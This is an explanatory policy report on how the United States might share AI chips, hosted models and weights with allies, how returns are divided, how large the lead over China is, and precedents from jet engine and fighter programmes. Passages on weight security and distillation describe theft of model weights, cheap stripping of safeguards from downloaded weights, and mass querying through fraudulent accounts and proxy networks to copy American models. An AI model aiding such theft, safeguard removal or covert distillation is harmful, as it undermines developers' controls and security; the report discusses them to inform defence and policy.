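# Sharing advanced AI technology among allies and dividing the returns

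## What can be shared, and who holds it?

Sharing advanced AI technology among allies means that the state whose firms hold the most capable AI, currently the United States, lets friendly governments and foreign firms buy, license, use or co-own parts of it, and that everyone involved divides the money. Technology flows in both directions, because partner states and the firms based in them already supply much of the hardware that American AI runs on. The two main questions are whether sharing would cause the United States to lose its lead over China, its main rival, and who gets paid.

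A data centre planned near Narvik, in northern Norway, is one example of such a transaction. In July 2025 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, announced the site with Nscale, a London firm that builds data centres for AI, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, Nscale and Aker expected to own equal shares of the site, which would have 100,000 Nvidia processors by the end of 2026 and 230 megawatts of capacity. OpenAI would be an early customer. Each owner was to commit about $500 million to a first phase of 20 megawatts, half of it as equity, according to Global Construction Review's *OpenAI, Nscale and Aker to build massive Stargate datacentre in Norway*. OpenAI's models would run on chips that Nvidia designs in the United States. TSMC makes those chips in Taiwan with Dutch machines and adds memory that comes mostly from South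 Korean firms.

The plan has since changed. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that Nscale will add more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at Narvik and Microsoft will rent them from 2027. The customer is now a different American company, but the building's supply chain is the same.

### The layers of production

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide AI production into 14 layers and 137 separate elements, though eight broad layers are enough to trace the money. Their report also shows that a country can "hold" an element either because its firms supply it or because it is produced there. Firms with headquarters in Switzerland supply nine elements, but only one of those is produced in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms supply one element, while four are produced in Vietnam. A government has different options in the two cases,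 and having a headquarters or a factory in its country does not prove that it controls the element.

**Chip design** is mostly American. Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and over 66% of the computing capacity, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI hardware. Google came second with its TPU chips. Amazon and AMD, also American, had smaller shares, and China's Huawei made roughly 6% of the chips in 2025. These are fairly loose estimates. The database behind them, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, covers only those five designers and relies on revenue figures, analysts and press reports. Most of its numbers have error bars spanning a factor of about two. The shares are also nearly a year old, and Google is growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that TPU shipments in the third quarter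 of 2026 were equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s (the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024), double the quarter before.

**Manufacturing equipment** makers include the best-known chokepoint supplier, ASML of the Netherlands. A chokepoint supplier is a firm whose product has no near substitute, so production stops without it. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Chip plants also need machines that deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material. The leading suppliers of these are American and Japanese, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron.

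**Fabrication** of leading AI chips happens almost entirely at TSMC, mainly in Taiwan, although the company is investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. The usual market shares understate its position in AI chips because they cover chips of every kind. Counterpoint Research (2026) gives TSMC 75% of the market among firms that only make chips for others in the third quarter of 2026, against 6% for Samsung and 5% for China's SMIC. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, forecasts 44% for the year, on a wider definition that also counts firms making their own chips. The main exception to TSMC's near-monopoly on AI chips is Huawei, which relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls prevent it from using TSMC.

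TSMC also does the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into one unit. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together take roughly 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity.

**Memory** for AI chips means high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor. Three firms make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The two South Korean firms together hold more than four fifths, though SK Hynix's own share was 64% a year earlier. China's CXMT has grown from 4% to 10% of the overall market for DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM, but it does not appear among the HBM suppliers.

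**Data centres and energy** show the difference between location and ownership most clearly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The first figure is based on where chips are located and the second on who owns them, so chips that Microsoft owned in Norway would count only towards the second.

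Cheap electricity, which partners often present as their contribution to this layer, may not matter much. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper, Lokshin (2026) models 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12–20%, because hardware dominates the cost of computing and sells at a world price. Modest problems with regulation, finance or trust can erase an advantage of that size. If this is right, Narvik's hydropower matters less than Norway's stable laws and its alignment with the buyer. However, the result comes from a calibrated model and concerns the price of power, not whether a grid can supply a large site at all. Where it cannot, low prices do not help because the chips cannot run.

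**Model weights** are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. The weights of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, belong mainly to American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, followed by Chinese firms. There is no standard measure of market share, but the computing power used in training is a reasonable proxy. In a chart that Poleg draws from Epoch AI's model database, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power that went into training frontier models as of August 2026. A developer can hold frontier weights without holding a similarly large share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had under 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of some 16 million in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

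**Training know-how** is even harder to count, because it sits in people's heads and in unpublished methods. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta appears to have struggled to reach the frontier despite abundant chips and data, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. The memo argues for a joint project among such countries, which is a reason to treat the figure with caution. The count would include, for example, a Canadian who has worked at a laboratory in California for ten years, so it better reflects whom partners might persuade to return than the know-how they have now.

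**Applications** are the products built on the models, from chatbots to hospital software. *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), a paper that urges Washington to promote AI exports, puts the United States ahead here too. Revenue is a rough check on that claim. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together from AI. That comparison counts sales of access to models as well as applications, and it leaves out the many firms in partner countries that build products on other companies' models.

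American firms are strongest in chip design and AI models, the two ends of the supply chain, while partners hold most of the manufacturing in between.

### Five forms of sharing

Firms and states can pass these things on in five ways. The practical difference lies in what the provider can take back.

| Form | What changes hands | Who can withdraw it later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sale of goods | Ownership of a chip, a machine or a batch of memory | Nobody, after delivery. The seller can refuse repairs, software updates and the next order |
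| Licence of technology | The right to use a design, a patent or a set of weights, usually with the files themselves | The licensor can end the right on the terms of the contract, but cannot make the licensee forget what it has learned |
| Hosted access | Use of a model or chips over a network, while the owner keeps possession | The owner, within minutes |
| Joint venture | Shares in a new company, to which each partner gives money, land or technology | Each partner, on the terms of the agreement. What it has put in generally stays until a sale or winding-up |
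| Jointly owned project | A share in a common asset, such as the weights of a jointly trained model, and a vote on its use | No member alone, if the founding agreement is well drafted. Whoever has the machines on its soil keeps a physical advantage |

A government can forbid its firms to deliver anything in the table, usually by refusing an export licence (permission to send a controlled item abroad).

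A developer can share a model by licensing its weights or by hosting it and giving partners access. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, though Abecassis and colleagues note that Meta's licence for its Llama models rules out most military uses. A defence ministry that ignored such a term would still have a working model, but no legal right to run it. With hosted access, the ministry has no copy, and Abecassis and colleagues stress that the provider may restrict, degrade or end the service. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes how the large cloud companies host models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a foreign customer can depend on the developer, the cloud company and the government with authority over both. Hosted access therefore suits a leading state that fears losing its technology, and partners are wary of building anything essential on it.

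Hosting a data centre gives a country some leverage, but no right to the weights of the models that run there. If Microsoft runs an American model at Narvik, for example, Norway's leverage comes from governing the land and the power supply. The joint venture that Nscale and Aker planned in 2025 would not have given Norway a right to the weights either, because a joint venture shares only what the partners put into it. The two companies were to share a building and its rents, and neither was bringing a model or a chip design.

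The members of a jointly owned project would own the AI itself. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a project led by the United States, in which allied governments and companies would carry out the largest training runs together at heavily secured sites. Access to scarce chips would be a main reason to join. Abecassis and colleagues instead want middle-sized economies to build an alternative to the leader's project, without the United States, and cite the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

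### Revenue, profit and surplus

Arguments about who gets paid often go wrong because people confuse revenue, profit and surplus. Revenue is what a firm's customers pay it. Profit is what remains after costs. Surplus is what the partners earn together beyond the sum of what each could earn without the arrangement.

The first two differ greatly in AI hardware. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent about $52 billion on components for their AI chips in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and by the end of the year memory made up around two thirds of the cost, according to Epoch AI. That $52 billion is a cost to the four companies but revenue to TSMC and the memory makers, which use it to pay for their own plants and for machines from firms such as ASML. Adding up revenue along the chain therefore counts the same dollars several times.

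Surplus needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Write v(N) for the combined profit of all the partners working together, and v(i) for the profit that partner i could make without the arrangement. Then

surplus = v(N) − [v(1) + v(2) + … + v(n)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner of a Norwegian site could make $20 million a year by renting it to another industry, and that an American cloud company could make $60 million a year by putting its chips elsewhere. Together they make $100 million, which is $20 million more than they would make separately. They can bargain only over this surplus, since neither will accept less than it could get alone. If the site owner gets $25 million, it has a quarter of the joint profit and also a quarter of the surplus, $5 million. If it gets $30 million, it has 30% of the profit but half of the surplus.

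The alternatives are the hard part to measure, and they change. At Narvik, Nscale's alternative to one American tenant was another American tenant. TSMC had plenty of other customers in 2024 and 2025, when AI chips from the four American designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity. HBM, by contrast, goes almost entirely into AI chips, so a memory maker without those buyers would have to switch its plants to ordinary memory. How much such alternatives strengthen a chokepoint supplier's bargaining position depends on the rule the partners use to divide the surplus.

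The returns must be divided both between firms and between states. Firms divide the money through prices, rents, licence fees and dividends. States receive taxes, wages for their residents and a secure supply of computing power, which is harder to price. The two divisions need not match. When TSMC makes chips in Arizona, American workers earn the wages and a Taiwanese company earns the profit. When Microsoft rents chips in Narvik, Norway can tax the site, but most of the value of the AI models run there goes to US firms. A government may therefore press for terms its own firms would not seek, such as a local factory that costs more to run, and a firm may sign a deal that leaves its home state with very little.

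## Can the leading state share AI technology and stay ahead?

How much AI technology the United States can share without losing its lead depends partly on how large that lead is. Estimates from 2026 range from almost no lead over China to about nine months, and much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things.

### The size of the lead

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, four months or 8 points behind the best closed ones. That gap is a fair proxy for China's lag, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

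A gap of four months seems inconsistent with a gap of 8 points. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes about seven months. The two measures probably differ because the gap in months is counted from the day an American model first reached the Chinese model's score, while the gap in points compares the Chinese model with the best American model today. A big American release immediately widens the gap in points but doesn't change the gap in months.

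Scores also rise in jumps as new models come out, so two models rarely have the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 lists three ways to measure a Chinese model's lag despite this: from the next American model above it, from the next one below, or from a smooth line through all the American models. Kimi K3, which the Beijing firm Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3. Using Epoch AI's scores, the three methods give it a lag of 4.4, 5.3 and about 5 months. The uncertainty in K3's score matters more than the choice of method, since it could change the lag by roughly two months either way.

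The US government's estimates are somewhat larger. CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in May 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. The owners of two of the benchmarks had kept the answers private, so developers could not have trained on them. The Decoder, a German AI news site, objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap rather than the widening one CAISI finds. CAISI's next estimate was smaller. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model, released in June, level with an OpenAI model from December overall (a six-month lag) and with an Anthropic model from February in hacking skill (a four-month lag).

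The gap between the models in that assessment also depends heavily on the choice of test. On a set of hard school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 got 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 got 41.7% and GPT-5.5 got 78.0%. A comparison that uses only tests both models have nearly mastered will find almost no gap. This is one reason to be careful with figures such as the 2.7% in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), or the "around 3 percent" in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Converting a difference in percent into months also requires knowing how fast the scores rise.

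The sharpest disagreement was over K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead, based on a ranking in which people compare models' work on the visible parts of websites. K3 came first in that ranking, but The Decoder notes that it solved only about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level math problems, while some American models came close to 90%. British and American government testers also measured hacking ability with a simulated attack on a company network. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models to step 28.5.

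That advantage in hacking may have lasted only a couple of months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on China, cites an American developer's September 2026 finding that the newest model from Zhipu, the company that makes GLM, could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview. That American model had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee concludes that nobody should assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity any more. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute also sees the overall gap narrowing, and estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

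All these methods measure the gap by release dates, but American developers sometimes hold back finished models, which makes their lead look smaller than it is. A forum comment titled *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* points out that Anthropic already had Mythos in February 2026, while Moonshot probably released its spring model within weeks of finishing it. The commenter thinks this difference alone turns an apparent gap of two months into about six, though that number is a guess.

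An American model, Claude Fable 5.2, then reached 174 on the index in November, about 6 points above the earlier trend, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). Epoch AI's September table stops in mid-August, when K3 still had the best Chinese score. The best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year from January 2025 to July 2026. If that continued, the gap in November was near 13 points, or about six months, counting back to when an American model first reached the Chinese score. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months in late November. Four to nine months seems a reasonable range for general ability, though the gap in hacking is less certain.

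### What leaks, and what the owner can take back

Hosted access is the safest form of AI technology to share with a partner, because the owner can end it at once and only the content of the answers can leak. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how Washington could trade AI benefits for cooperation, lists ways to reduce the risk of leaks further. The owner could offer a model that is one to three generations old or does only one job, filter the answers, monitor use in real time, or limit the model's speed and the number of copies. Each measure also makes the offer less attractive to the partner.

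Foreign buyers learn very little about how to make a chip from owning one, much as an ally can fly a jet with a sealed engine core without learning to build the engine. But they can give a Chinese firm access to computing power by reselling the chips or by renting them out over a network without moving them. A US rule of November 2026 deals with this kind of remote access. The seller cannot recall delivered chips, but an American cloud company can switch off those it still owns in a partner's country. All chips also lose value as better ones appear.

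Placing model weights in a partner's secure site is riskier, because anyone who stole a copy would have the full model and could run it without monitoring. Safeguards inside the model would not help much, since the House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of stripping them from downloaded weights at a few thousand dollars of computing. Ordering the partner to delete its weights would not remove a copy that had already been stolen.

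Protecting weights therefore means making them hard to copy. The owner can encrypt them whenever they are outside the processors, give very few people access, and cap the rate at which data leaves the site. A cap can slow copying without blocking the model's answers, because the answers are much smaller than the weights. If a model took up a terabyte and the site could send out only one megabyte per second, copying it over the network would take nearly 12 days, long enough for someone to notice. The cap would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk, or a host government from seizing the site.

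Training know-how leaks the most and nobody can withdraw it, because engineers take it with them when they change employers. It also stays useful longer than a stolen model, which falls behind the frontier within months, since people who know how to train a model can build its successor.

### Reasons to share and reasons to hold back

Supporters of sharing usually argue first that foreign sales help pay for the research that keeps the United States ahead. One objection is that American firms are hardly short of money. Private AI investment was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web. But those figures leave out Chinese state funding, and American investors are paying partly for the prospect of selling to the whole world. A better objection is that advanced chips are scarce. While TSMC's packaging lines are full,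 each processor sent to a partner leaves one fewer for American laboratories.

Allied inputs are a stronger reason to share, because American designers cannot make leading chips without them. The foreign suppliers would probably sell to their best customers anyway, but Washington also wants their governments to refuse sales to China, which costs the suppliers money. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering protection and financial benefits in return for that cooperation, and gives Taiwan as an example.

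Another argument is that customers who build on American products will stay with them. *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* urges Washington to sign up treaty allies and undecided states in the Global South before China has a credible alternative. It adds that companies left to themselves will favour lucrative partners over strategic ones. But the House Homeland Security Committee found American businesses adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good. If American firms will switch, foreign firms will too. The committee also reported that replacing a model can take months of work, and that some Chinese licences now make large commercial users negotiate separate terms. Customers can therefore be tied to a supplier, but mainly through the systems they build around its model, and China can tie customers this way too.

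Sharing may also give partners less reason to build rival systems, but only if they trust that their access will last. A government that fears losing hosted access may use the American service and still keep a national project going.

The worst case in sharing is that someone steals the model's weights. Each additional site that holds them adds to the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every site has an independent 2% chance per year of losing the weights. Five sites then have a combined risk of 9.6%, and a sixth raises it to 11.4%, or more if it is less secure than the others. The leading state can avoid this added risk by keeping the weights at home and giving partners hosted access. That is enough for most civilian uses, but not for a defence ministry that needs the model to work when the cable to the United States is cut.

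Hosted access to models does nothing about chips that a buyer has already resold, so the risk of diversion needs a different response. The practical one is to favour data centres run by known operators over sales to intermediaries. An inspector can count the processors in a data centre, but finding out who rents them is harder and depends on the operator checking its customers.

Finally, a partner that learns to train frontier models may become a competitor or pass the knowledge on to China, deliberately or not. Supporters of sharing can answer that most arrangements transfer no such knowledge. This is true of chips and hosted models, which is why those arrangements disappoint partners who want to build an industry.

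### How much does distillation matter?

A developer can distill an American model without breaking into its maker's systems. It opens many accounts, asks the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee, which drew on the agencies' advisory, describes proxy networks and fraudulent accounts that hid who was asking the questions. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models.

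Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in talks in July as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

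The test results fit both views to some extent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so weak at exploits. This is plausible because American services block many requests of this kind, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. But Zhipu's September model then came close to Mythos Preview at the same task, and Mythos Preview had never been on general sale. Zhipu may have learned from other American models, but it is hard to explain that result by copying alone. Distillation therefore looks like one factor among several rather than the main one. How large a factor it is remains unknown because the developers do not publish what they train on.

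The way the leading state shares AI technology with allies matters as much as the amount it shares. The accounts allegedly used for distillation were on commercial services that sell to customers around the world. Closing an allied ministry's access would not have stopped them, but checking who was behind each account might have. Sharing makes distillation worse mainly if it creates resellers or partner services that check their users less carefully than the developer does.

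### A small model of the gap

The following model is an illustration, with round numbers. Let G be the gap in index points, a the points that the leader gains each year by its own work, and b the points that the rival gains by its own work. Let k be the share of the gap that leaks to the rival each year through distillation, theft, published research and people who change jobs. Then

yearly change in G = a − b − kG.

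A large gap leaks more than a small one, since there is more to copy. The gap stops changing when the leak equals the difference in the two sides' own progress, kG = a − b, so it settles at

G = (a − b)/k.

With a = 14, b = 8 and k = 0.75, the gap settles at 8 points, or about seven months of the leader's progress. The rival then gains 14 points a year, as the leader does, with 8 from its own work and 6 from the leak. The table shows what happens when one or two of these numbers change. Its last column is the gap divided by the leader's speed.

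| Case | a | b | k | Gap in points | Gap in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 14 | 8 | 0.75 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| Sharing increases the leak | 14 | 8 | 0.90 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Sharing increases the leak and speeds up the leader | 15.2 | 8 | 0.90 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Refusing to share slows the leader | 13 | 8 | 0.75 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Refusing to share drives the rival to do more itself | 14 | 9 | 0.75 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

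If sharing raises k to 0.9, the leader must advance 15.2 points a year, about 9% faster, to keep the 8-point gap. Keeping the same gap in months takes about 16.5 points a year, or 18% faster, because a faster leader covers 8 points in less time. Refusing to share is no safer if it slows the leader's own progress by 1 point a year, for example because partners stop cooperating on chips or export controls. The gap in points is then the same as with the extra leak from sharing.

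The changes also take time. After k rises to 0.9, half of the loss occurs in about the first nine months (ln 2 divided by k), so a government that sees no effect one quarter after it begins sharing can conclude very little from that.

In the model, distillation raises k, while diverted chips and training know-how raise b. Each extra point of b narrows the leader's gap, G, by 1.3 points for as long as the increase lasts. A theft of the newest weights would instead cut G to about zero at once, but G would grow back to roughly 4 points within a year. Leaked know-how can therefore do more damage than a single theft over a long enough period, though the months just after a theft could matter most.

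The leader's speed is the best known of these numbers, at about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's trend, though the jump in November may mean that it has risen. That trend already includes the effect of whatever sharing took place, so it cannot be used to work out how much foreign revenue or allied inputs added. For the rival, the scores give only the total of about 12 points a year, which is b plus the leak. The gap between the best American and the best Chinese model ranged from about 3 to 11 points over the same period and averaged around 7. At that average, k was about 0.6 if b was 8, 0.14 if b was 11, and 1 if b was 5. The distillation dispute is in effect about which of these is right, and the index alone cannot settle it. The scores also don't separate leaks through partners from leaks through ordinary sales, so the rise from 0.75 to 0.9 is an assumption.

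The model also leaves out things that could change the answer. It treats *a* as fixed, but better AI can speed up AI research, which may help the leader extend its lead. It uses a single score for all AI capabilities, so it would not have shown how fast the gap in hacking closed. It also leaves out how many chips each side has to run its AI on, and it gives no value to what the partners gain, including the help they could offer the leader in a crisis.

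### Strategic benefit-sharing

Sharing AI can be a way to win other states' cooperation as well as a commercial decision with security risks. *Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes strategic benefit-sharing, which means offering other states money, access to AI or protection to persuade them to join a coalition or to discourage them from racing to build the most advanced systems themselves.

The first purpose is to bring states into a coalition on safe development. In *Chips for Peace*, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that the essay builds on, members would regulate AI at home and agree not to spread dangerous capabilities, and a share of the benefits would compensate them for the burden. The second purpose is to protect the American lead, so that the United States has time to slow down and do more safety work. Washington might even offer China narrow AI systems that are useful mainly for defence,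 in exchange for credible promises to stop certain high-risk projects and not to steal model weights. In the model, the leader accepts a larger k to get a smaller b. With the starting numbers, a deal that lowered b from 8 to 7 would keep the 8-point gap as long as k stayed below about 0.88.

The essay distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver largely unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it. Benefits include aid, investment and monitored access to a model, whereas power could mean unmonitored access to the best models or a real vote on their use. The distinction is blurry, since a very large, irrevocable payment begins to resemble power-sharing. A state that would have to give up its own frontier programme may want power, because if it received only benefits, it could be left with nothing if the leading state broke the deal.

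Suppose a country values its own AI programme at 10 and the American offer at 15. If it believes the United States will keep its word with probability p, and it gets nothing if the United States doesn't, the offer is worth 15p. It should accept only if p is above two thirds. If p were one half, the United States would have to make an offer that the country valued at more than 20.

The essay lists several ways to raise p: a record of kept promises, outside inspection, small reversible steps before large ones, treaties that Congress ratifies, and valuable assets held in escrow that a side would lose if it broke the deal. It cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent, since the United States gained allies and markets by helping Western Europe rebuild after the Second World War. The comparison helps explain why a leading state might share AI technology, but it is less useful for judging the risk,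 because much of that aid was money and goods, which a rival could not copy.

These tools may also fail when they are needed most. If partners expect advanced AI to make the United States strong enough to break any promise with little consequence, they have reason to refuse deals that would otherwise suit them. The essay does not resolve this problem.

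## What happened when the United States shared jet engine and fighter technology?

Jet engines and fighters are a closer precedent for AI than the Marshall Plan, because a partner that receives the technology can learn from it and later compete. The United States protected its lead in a different way in each of three large projects. It sealed the most advanced part of the CFM56 airliner engine, withheld some of the knowledge behind Japan's FS-X fighter, and kept control of the F-35's software.

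### The CFM56 engine

In April 1970, executives of Snecma, a state-owned French maker of military engines, met managers of General Electric (GE) in Boston and proposed building an airliner engine together. Snecma had already tried Rolls-Royce and Pratt & Whitney without much success, according to *'Bowled Over With A Feather'* (Kennedy, 2019), GE's own history of the venture. The two firms signed an agreement in November 1971, according to CFM International, the joint company they later founded.

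GE planned to contribute the core of the F101, an engine it was developing for the US Air Force's B-1 bomber. The core is the most demanding part of a jet engine. In it, a compressor squeezes air, a combustor burns fuel in it, and a turbine extracts enough energy to drive the compressor. Snecma would make the fan at the front and the low-pressure parts.

The Nixon administration refused GE an export licence in 1972, objecting that a foreign government would get technology paid for by American taxpayers years before the B-1 entered service. In early 1973 GE proposed a compromise in which it would delay exporting the engine's core until late 1974, take charge of assembling the engine, and run the most sensitive tests in the United States. *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for International Economic Affairs (Flanigan)* presented the arguments to Nixon.

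The Defense Department still preferred to deny the licence. But the engine would cost about $350 million to develop, and neither GE nor Pratt & Whitney seemed willing to fund such a project alone. Both also believed they needed European partners to keep selling in Europe. Flanigan expected that the venture would make the United States lose some of its traditional market and make Snecma a stronger competitor in the long run. He recommended approval anyway, partly because American participation would make an all-European engine consortium less likely.

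Nixon approved the licence on the condition that France sign an agreement on the physical security of the technology and promise not to seek new European tariffs on American aircraft. The tariff promise was in effect a trade concession in exchange for the technology.

GE built the cores in the United States and shipped them to France. Under the early rules, GE employees attached the French parts in a locked room that even Snecma's president could not enter. White House papers circulated by Connor (1976), in *Approval of an International Jet Engine Cooperative Arrangement*, say the French were denied access to the core because the Pentagon had paid for it and because Snecma was so much less experienced that knowledge would have flowed only from GE to Snecma. The papers add that GE was "privately pleased" with the restriction, which also protected its secrets from Snecma.

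The same papers dealt with a rival engine that Pratt & Whitney wanted to build with Rolls-Royce and two smaller German and Italian partners. President Ford allowed Rolls-Royce to work on the engine's core. Rolls-Royce was already one of the world's three leading engine makers and would have refused a subordinate role. Pratt & Whitney had also developed the technology with its own money. Ford strictly limited what the German and Italian firms could learn, and the licence required separate approval to transfer a list of data labelled "Crown Jewels". The terms therefore depended on how much each partner already knew. Rolls-Royce soon left the project, so the terms were never tested in large-scale production.

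GE and Snecma divide the revenue from their engines equally. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, explains in a sponsored article that they never share costs and that each company owns the intellectual property in its own modules. Suppose, hypothetically, that an engine brings in $10 million, and that GE spends $4 million on its modules and Snecma $4.5 million. GE earns $1 million and Snecma $0.5 million. If Snecma cuts its costs by $100,000, it keeps the whole saving. Neither partner has to audit the other, and neither can pass on its overspending. But they have to divide the modules sensibly at the start, because the partner with the more expensive ones gets no extra revenue.

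The US government was also to get a share. It had spent about $100 million on the relevant part of the bomber engine. GE offered a royalty of $20,000 per engine, which it expected to bring in about $80 million, implying sales of roughly 4,000 engines. The Defense Department wanted $100 million, half of it in advance. By mid-2018 the partners had built more than 32,000 CFM56s, about eight times as many as GE's offer implied. According to Kennedy, the royalty ran for only several years, so it probably didn't cover most of the additional engines.

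For years, the government's caution about sales looked justified. The CFM56 had no orders in its first five years, and in April 1979 the partners were two weeks from freezing development when United Airlines ordered it. They were also lucky that Pratt & Whitney, which dominated the market for smaller airliners, failed to update its engine for the new Boeing 737, according to FlightGlobal. The joint company has now delivered more than 42,500 engines, including the CFM56's successor, the LEAP.

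GE therefore did very well from sharing, while Pratt & Whitney lost ground to a half-French competitor. Flanigan's forecast about Snecma was also right. The company, now called Safran Aircraft Engines, later took charge of the core of another airliner engine, the SaM146, built with a Russian partner. This is weak evidence that secrets leaked from GE's sealed core, because Snecma could have learned from its long experience with complete military engines. The United States also kept some control. Safran assembles LEAP engines for China's C919 airliner in France, but GE ships the cores from the United States, so Washington could stop the supply of those engines by refusing GE a licence.

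### The FS-X fighter

In the mid-1980s, Japan planned to develop its own fighter, the FS-X, to replace an ageing one. From 1985, American officials pressed it to modify an American aircraft instead. According to *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell 1995), a history from the research institute RAND, they wanted the two countries' forces to use compatible equipment and did not want Japan to build an independent defence industry. In November 1988, the governments agreed to develop a new version of the American F-16 together. The United States would supply the F-16's technical data and Japan would pay for everything.

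Critics in Congress called the agreement a giveaway to America's toughest economic rival. GAO (1989), the audit office of Congress, found that the Defense and State Departments had negotiated it without consulting the Commerce Department. Congress passed a resolution imposing conditions, President Bush vetoed it, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. The administration had meanwhile asked Japan for further assurances, which caused considerable anger there. Development began only in April 1990, almost five years after the first talks.

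The US Air Force checked the F-16 data before releasing it. Washington also withheld the most advanced engine technology and the source code for the flight control computer, which the aircraft needs to fly safely. The controls on F-16 data worked fairly well, but GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995) found gaps in export licensing. State Department export licences for the programme had risen from 75 to 518 since June 1992, and agencies did not routinely tell each other what they had approved. In one case the State Department licensed a very sensitive F-16 item without asking the Defense Department.

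Withholding the source code hurt both sides. Japan had to write its own flight control software, which American officials in 1995 considered the only serious technical obstacle to the first flight. The prototype flew that year, about two years later than planned. By then the United States had agreed to treat the software as Japanese technology, so American firms would need a licence to use it.

American firms were to receive 40% of the development budget. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1992) found that costs had already risen by about 70% from an initial estimate of $1.1 billion. The American share grew from a projected $480 million to about $1.2 billion. Because that share was a fixed percentage, American suppliers received more when the project went over budget, and Japan paid for the increase.

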